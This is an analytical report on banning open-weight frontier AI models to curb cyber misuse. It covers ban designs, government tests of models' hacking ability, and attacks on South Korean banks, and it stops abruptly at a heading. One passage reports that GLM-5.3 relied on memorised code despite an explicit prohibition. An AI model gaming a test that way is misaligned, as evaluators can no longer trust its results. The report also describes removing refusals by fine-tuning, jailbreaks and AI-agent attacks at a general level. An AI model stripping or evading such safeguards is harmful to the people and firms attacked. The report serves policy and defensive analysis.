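# Banning open-weight frontier AI models to limit cyber misuse: whether the United States and China could do it, and what it would mean for allies

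## Open-weight models and the kinds of ban under discussion

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has put its weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the weights and the computers to run them has a working model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls. This may be a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

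Researchers and businesses had long argued about the merits of open release, but governments took little interest until the models became better at hacking. During 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing discussed restricting open-weight models, and many commentators now refer to a "ban". In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Neither question can be answered without specifying which act the law would forbid, and to whom.

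### What publication gives away

Many people call these models "open source". *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes the term as imprecise shorthand, because the developers do not usually release their training data or code. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) uses "open models" for everything from releases of code, data and weights to releases of weights alone. Whether a release includes the data and code matters more to science than to security. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without them, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes, but the weights are enough to run the model and to retrain it for another purpose.

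Publishing usually means uploading the files to a repository such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. Anyone who downloads the files has an exact copy, which they can run without contacting the developer and pass on to others. Deleting the upload does not remove these copies. Özcan and colleagues write that such models have "no undo button", and Hedlin (2026) likewise writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that they lack a "kill switch". The developer's licence still applies, but it is a weak constraint. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but users in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Hardware is a more practical limit, because some open-weight models need specialised machines, though others run on a personal device.

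The developer of a closed service can see requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model overnight. Monitoring and account bans are safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They are part of the service, so they don't apply once someone downloads a model and runs it independently. Training can also teach a model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are stored in the weights and included in the download, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), puts the price of removing them from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing. Users who mean no harm can also weaken safeguards by accident when they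 fine-tune a model for something else.

A derivative model is one made by further training, compressing or merging a published model. Derivatives can be hard to recognise. Anysphere, the American maker of the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

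Even when a model's weights are secret, other developers can try to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This requires only access to the service that offers the model. According to Bot Mutiny, American security agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale.

### Who publishes weights and who keeps them

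A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, open or closed. In late 2026 the leading frontier models are closed and American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their Claude, GPT and Gemini models only as services. Anthropic at first withheld one model, Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged it too dangerous.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3 (made by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). Two House committees also named MiniMax when they opened their investigation of Chinese models in April 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

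In the United States, Nvidia publishes the open-weight Nemotron models and Google publishes the open-weight Gemma models. Google's Gemini models are closed, so a law on open-weight models would affect only part of its business. Meta has released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device, and the start-up Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July 2026. American open-weight models trail the Chinese ones. In the independent ranking that the House committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France.

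The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the lag for cyber abilities was four to seven months.

### Allies and revocable access

The American allies with the most at stake are Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the member states of the European Union. A few EU members, including Ireland and Austria, have no defence treaty with the United States, but they buy AI in the same market and under the same rules as the rest of the EU.

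Suppose a Danish hospital drafts its discharge letters with a closed American model. Its access is revocable, meaning that the provider or the provider's government can end it at will. Foreign users of two American models lost access in June 2026. If the hospital instead runs a downloaded model on its own servers, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off.

A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model cannot count on getting the next version. The developer may stop publishing, or may publish on stricter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Allied dependence is the extent to which allied countries rely on AI when their access to it can be revoked. A ban on new open-weight releases would leave the hospital's copy working, but the hospital would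 become more dependent as that copy aged and the better replacements were all closed.

### Four measures that share a name

The word "ban" covers at least four legal measures, and they bind different people.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | A country's own developers | Publishing the weights of certain models | Selling the same models as closed services; using models that foreign developers publish |
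| Use ban | People, firms or agencies inside the country | Using, hosting or selling certain models, usually foreign ones | Publication abroad, and use by everyone outside the country |
| Export control | Anyone who would send the technology out of the country | Transferring weights to foreign countries or foreign persons without a government licence | Use at home and, in many designs, foreigners' use through an online service |
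| Conditional rule | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Publishing before a test, a licence or a waiting period is complete | Publishing weaker models at once, and stronger ones after meeting the conditions |

Most American commentators who discuss prohibiting open-weight models mean a ban on releasing them. Hedlin, who opposes the idea, cites a prediction from AI safety experts that such a ban will come "before too long". An American release ban would bind Nvidia, Google and Meta but leave the Chinese models GLM and Kimi untouched, while the same law in China would stop most of the world's strongest open-weight releases. Neither country's ban would remove versions already in circulation.

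Use bans can be wide or narrow, and the proposals before Congress are narrow. On 20 November 2026 the two House chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would also cover federal agencies' own systems, with a narrow waiver. It would not stop a private company such as Airbnb from continuing to answer guests with customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. In July, Trump administration officials had considered similarly limited steps, including procurement restrictions and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

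Reports of a coming "ban" sometimes refer to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's roster of foreign companies to which Americans may not export controlled goods and technology without a licence. Zhipu is on the list, yet anyone can still download its newest model for free, which suggests that listing does not block access to published weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, however, describes listing as a step that would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology.

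Export controls suit goods that cross a border at a known moment, but posting model weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once. An export control therefore restricts open-weight models only if it covers publication, which makes it in effect a ban on release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but accepts that developers lose control once the weights are public.

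China's latest draft export rules lean towards exempting open-source models. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48). The proposal excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that new open-source releases would get an automatic licence more or less on filing. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through APIs, websites and apps, because the technology would not leave China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between letting people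 use a service and transferring the underlying technology.

Even so, the draft set off talk that China was closing off AI exports. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, rebutted this in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026). It contrasted Beijing's approach with a January 2025 American framework that would have controlled some advanced model weights according to their destination. The Trump administration dropped that framework before companies had to comply.

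Under a conditional rule, developers may publish a model once they have met the terms. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, with stricter treatment for more capable models. Someone must then decide how to separate the tiers. Size is easy to measure, and it varied by a factor of about 400 among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models of mid-2025, but it is no longer a perfect guide to what a model can do. A test of hacking ability is a more direct measure of the risk of cyber misuse, provided that someone competent runs it before release.

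A conditional rule can also amount to a release ban, depending on its terms. If a regulator required safeguards that downloaders could not remove, and developers did not know how to build them, no model above the threshold would qualify for release. The European Union has not gone nearly that far. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

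### The position in early December 2026

Neither government had adopted a general ban on open-weight models by early December 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer in response to the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a new export rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but its announcement did not mention model weights. The House chairmen have only recommended a ban on use.

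Beijing has gone a little further on paper. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) repeats a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Public comment on the draft export list closed on 15 November, but a registration requirement in the same announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until a final list comes into force, exporters must register before they sell the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. Registration has not so far stopped publication. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then completed their open-source releases.

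## Controlled tests of open-weight models' cyber abilities

The case for restricting open-weight models depends on the assumption that they are good at hacking and reach that level soon after closed models do. Between July and October 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, as well as several companies, tested this by giving open and closed models the same tasks and comparing their scores. Most of the results put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, although the figure varies with the task, the model and the test setup.

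### The British estimate of the lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the lag. AISI chose Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

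The models first attempted 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled software does, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience typically needed to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt.

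GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The result is least certain at the top level, which had only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was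 seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind.

AISI gives the network test less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a small set of such simulations. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than most real ones, because they had no staff or software looking for intruders and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Even a perfect run would therefore not have shown that a model could break into a well-defended company.

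On the other hand, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks the study slightly underestimated their abilities as a result.

The lag was longer in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, at six to ten months. AISI describes those tests as similar to the 2026 ones but reports only the resulting range, so the narrowing of the lag is harder to check than the current figure.

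Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run of the network attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Still, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which partly makes up for DeepSeek's lower chance of success on each run.

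The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. The jump was largest in writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in software to attack it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

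### Kimi K3 falls short

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2 appeared, and promised the weights by 27 July. After the launch and before the weights came out, AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They published the results on 23 July in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

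The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 vulnerabilities that researchers have found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 along with the patch that fixed the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The grading software checks for 16 capabilities, from making the program crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. A model's score is the share of these capabilities it achieves across all 41 tasks.

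Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models averaged 20. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly available closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

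UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the comparison overstates the help an ordinary customer could get from a closed model. The testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

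Kimi K3 scored far below leading closed models but may be only three to five months behind them, by a very rough estimate that the two institutes did not make themselves. Earlier in July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, but its ExploitBench score was below the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, from April. The gap in scores is large because closed models improved so much in the spring.

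Kimi K3's shortfall was also uneven. It got 60% as far through the network attack as the leading American models, scored 42% as high on ExploitBench and failed entirely at the hardest kind of exploit. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained that way would have few examples of exploit writing to learn from. If this guess about Moonshot's training data is right, the shortfall came from how one company built one model, and another Chinese developer could avoid it.

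### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders of important software. They found that GLM-5.3, too, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Both models failed more than 85% of the time, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can keep trying.

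Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but government testers reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's 17 September assessment as finding GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with an ExploitBench test, which the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes in detail in *China's Open AI GLM-5.3 More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Exploit Ability* (2026).

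The Japanese testers nearly missed GLM-5.3's improvement over its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In their first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the model's earlier reasoning carried over from one exchange to the next, and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison. GLM-5.3 reached the highest tier of exploit on eight tasks, with arbitrary code execution on seven of them, while Opus 4.8 reached that tier once and GLM-5.2 never did. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost about $679, or under $17 each.

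The institute could not tell which of the three settings had changed the result. Under a conditional rule like the one described earlier, a regulator who ran only the first version of this test would have cleared GLM-5.3 because it appeared weaker than a model already in circulation. The institute warns that failure under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because people who download it can change the tools and instructions.

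The table below shows the three sets of government ExploitBench scores as percentages. The testers did not all use the same settings or number of attempts, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, July | UK AISI and CAISI, July | Japan's institute, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | not tested | 32% | not tested |
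| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | not given | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | not given | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | not yet released | not yet released | 52% |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | not given | not tested |
| Leading American models, average | Closed | not given | 76% | not tested |

Zhipu and CAISI both scored GLM-5.3 higher than the Japanese institute did. Zhipu reported about 8.7 points out of 16 (54%) and CAISI about 9.8 (61%), according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The Japanese institute allowed one attempt per task, whereas CAISI took the best of three. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows that the company credited the model with every capability it achieved across three rounds. All of these scores are close to Mythos Preview's 57%, which supports Anthropic's finding, but well below the 76% that the leading American models had averaged in July.

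ExploitBench is a limited measure of danger because it tests V8 by itself, without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. A model that takes control of V8 in the test has therefore not shown that it can break into someone's computer. The vulnerabilities are also public, so models may have seen write-ups or working exploits during training. For this reason, the Japanese institute says its results give no evidence that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws. But attackers can still use known flaws against organisations that are slow to install updates.

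The security firm Irregular found direct evidence of memorisation, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular's researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which could help it spot the researchers' changes. In a separate test, the model repeatedly did this even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory. High scores for finding flaws in well-known code may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model finds them in code it has never seen, such as a company's private software.

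### How long the lag is now

By most measures, open-weight models in autumn 2026 were still about half a year behind closed models in cyber ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights after two weeks of safety checks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That puts the lag at four to five months. Anthropic's figure is five months, counted to the date of its report in late September. These estimates all fall within the range that AISI gave before GLM-5.3 existed. Using the research group Epoch AI's index of combined cyber results, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

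The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report draws a more alarming conclusion from the match with Mythos Preview, that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The measurements do not show that the lag suddenly collapsed, since AISI's range already started at four months in July and Epoch AI's later estimate is slightly above six. The bigger change is that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can now build a complete exploit often enough to be useful, whereas GLM-5.2, like the closed models of February, rarely could.

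No single score covers every kind of hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. At writing exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A regulator who looked only at the scores for finding vulnerabilities would conclude that GLM-5.3 did not lag.

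Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models on long attacks than on single exploits. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required a chain of dependent steps through simulated networks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Irregular first saw this kind of progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AISI also found a longer lag on its network attack than on its narrow tasks.

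AISI considers the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. Mythos Preview's early users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A release ban would aim to lengthen the lag. The tests cannot show whether it would succeed, because they measure models that developers chose to publish, not how developers or attackers would behave under a ban.

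Controlled tests also cannot show how many attackers would use a capable open-weight model if they had one. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who opposes banning open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. A month is a short time to detect an attack, investigate it and identify the model used.

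### Safeguards after release

To limit misuse, Zhipu gave a small group of partners early access and held back the weights while they tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before. The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights. Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

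In simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own models and could have prepared them for attacks its staff already knew about, but other testers have found a similar contrast between open and closed models.

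CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without any stated bad intent. Some of this compliance is hard to avoid, because defenders also write exploits to test their own systems, and their requests may look the same as an attacker's. When the non-profit SaferAI ran a set of offensive hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but this did not hinder AISI's testing.

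These results probably understate the risk because the testers left the models' trained refusals in place. CAISI calls its figures a lower bound for that reason. The House committees estimated that removing the refusals would cost a few thousand dollars, which a criminal group could afford. A rule requiring developers to train in better refusals would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker, though it might deter casual misuse.

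Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can patch their services once they know of a jailbreak, but Zhipu cannot patch copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

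## Reported attacks and defences that used open-weight models

The US House Homeland Security Committee's joint report calls a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial firms "an early warning". Citing public reports, it says the attacker used a Chinese open-source testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators' findings largely support this account, but they also suggest that the attacker never downloaded DeepSeek's weights.

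### The South Korean breaches

The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 14 October, South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included four commercial banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

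The stolen data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, and at Shinhan also incomes and loan limits. Regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays a report that credit card information did leak, but the regulators' statement is more recent. Fraud is the more likely harm, since a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can easily pass for their bank. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3%, or 20 trillion won, in 11 days, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). Some of that fall may have been ordinary month-end movement.

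The testing tool, ARTEX, automates penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find the weak points. A Chinese security engineer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. ARTEX has to connect to a separate AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

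The evidence about which models the attacker used comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security firm CrowdStrike. The firm found ARTEX's settings and records of AI sessions in folders that the attacker had left publicly accessible on servers. ARTEX had run mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker had also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, a closed model, through Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but it can run on other companies' models, so its appearance in the headlines does not prove that Claude helped with the hacking. However, Reuters reported that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

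CrowdStrike published its report on 7 October, a day after Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The report weakens his point, although GLM-5.3 had only a supporting role.

The attacker's identity is much less certain than the choice of models. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on the choice of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use alone is weak evidence of nationality. In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Police traced 28 internet addresses and found that the attacker had used most of them to hide their tracks. In mid-October regulators were still investigating whether one group had carried out all the attacks, so CrowdStrike's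 findings may not apply to all 16 firms.

Although DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is an open-weight model, CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably used it through a reseller of online access to models. If the reseller passed requests on to DeepSeek's own service, a ban on releasing the weights would have made no difference, because DeepSeek could have sold the same model as a closed service. If the reseller ran its own copy, a ban could have prevented it from getting this model, but not older ones.

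An older or closed model would probably have been enough for much of the campaign. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes how the attacker avoided the banks' core networks and targeted less protected systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents. One likely technique was to try stolen passwords from earlier leaks, which criminals automated long before they had language models. When regulators inspected 555 financial firms, they found deficiencies such as missing security updates at 130 of them. None of this required the skill at writing exploits that set GLM-5.3 apart in tests, and the attacker used a different model for most of the work.

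An attacker could therefore have breached some of these firms with ordinary tools, but one person would have struggled to attack so many at once. An AI agent can look for weak points, adjust to what it finds and move on to the next target without supervision. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI had allowed "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". In July, The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* had still found no major incident of autonomous AI hacking in South Korea's financial sector. Shinhan had been testing its defences with generative AI since June, but still lost far more customer records than KB Kookmin or Hana.

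### China-linked groups and DeepSeek

Hackers tied to the Chinese state also favour DeepSeek, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle about the firm's research, reports that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. TeamT5 confirmed that three groups, Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi, had used AI in particular campaigns. BigGo Finance's *Chinese State-Linked Hackers Double Attack Volume With DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the hackers like DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little and has fairly weak restrictions on hacking. The article also reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, recorded an autonomous agent using DeepSeek to target more than 460 systems.

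The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more. Asia Business Daily reports that North Korea's Famous Chollima group used ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed models, and that CrowdStrike found the group's criminal activity had doubled in 2025. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, but together they give no reason to think that open-weight models increase attacks more than closed ones do. TeamT5's groups also use ChatGPT and Claude Code when these suit the job.

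A ban would probably do less to stop state hackers than to stop other attackers. An American release ban would not apply to DeepSeek, and under a Chinese ban, Beijing could still let its own hackers use the models. Those hackers would also still pay a low price if DeepSeek kept selling access online.

One attack may have depended on open models throughout. In August, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* described an attack that involved eight AI models and was "fully open source". But the attackers' choice of open models does not show that closed ones would have failed.

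### Misuse of closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic spotted the activity on its own service and banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. If the group had run a downloaded open-weight model, no provider could have cut off its access, but it might also have got less far, because the open-weight models of 2025 were weaker.

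On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published evidence of another kind of misuse in their joint advisory on the six Chinese developers that had distilled American models. The advisory's title, as the NSA gives it, refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies", not to attacks with open-weight models. MeriTalk reports that the developers had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

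The advisory still shows how much evidence the use of a closed service can leave behind. No agency could produce a similar count for a model that people run on their own machines. But the extraction went on for well over a year, which suggests that developers find it hard to shut out customers who keep returning under new names.

Outsiders sometimes notice the misuse of closed models too. Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* describes a phishing attack that the South Korean security firm detected in July 2025, by a state-sponsored group that had used ChatGPT to make sample images of military identity cards. Older image-editing software could also have produced a forged card, but with more effort.

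### The Hugging Face incident

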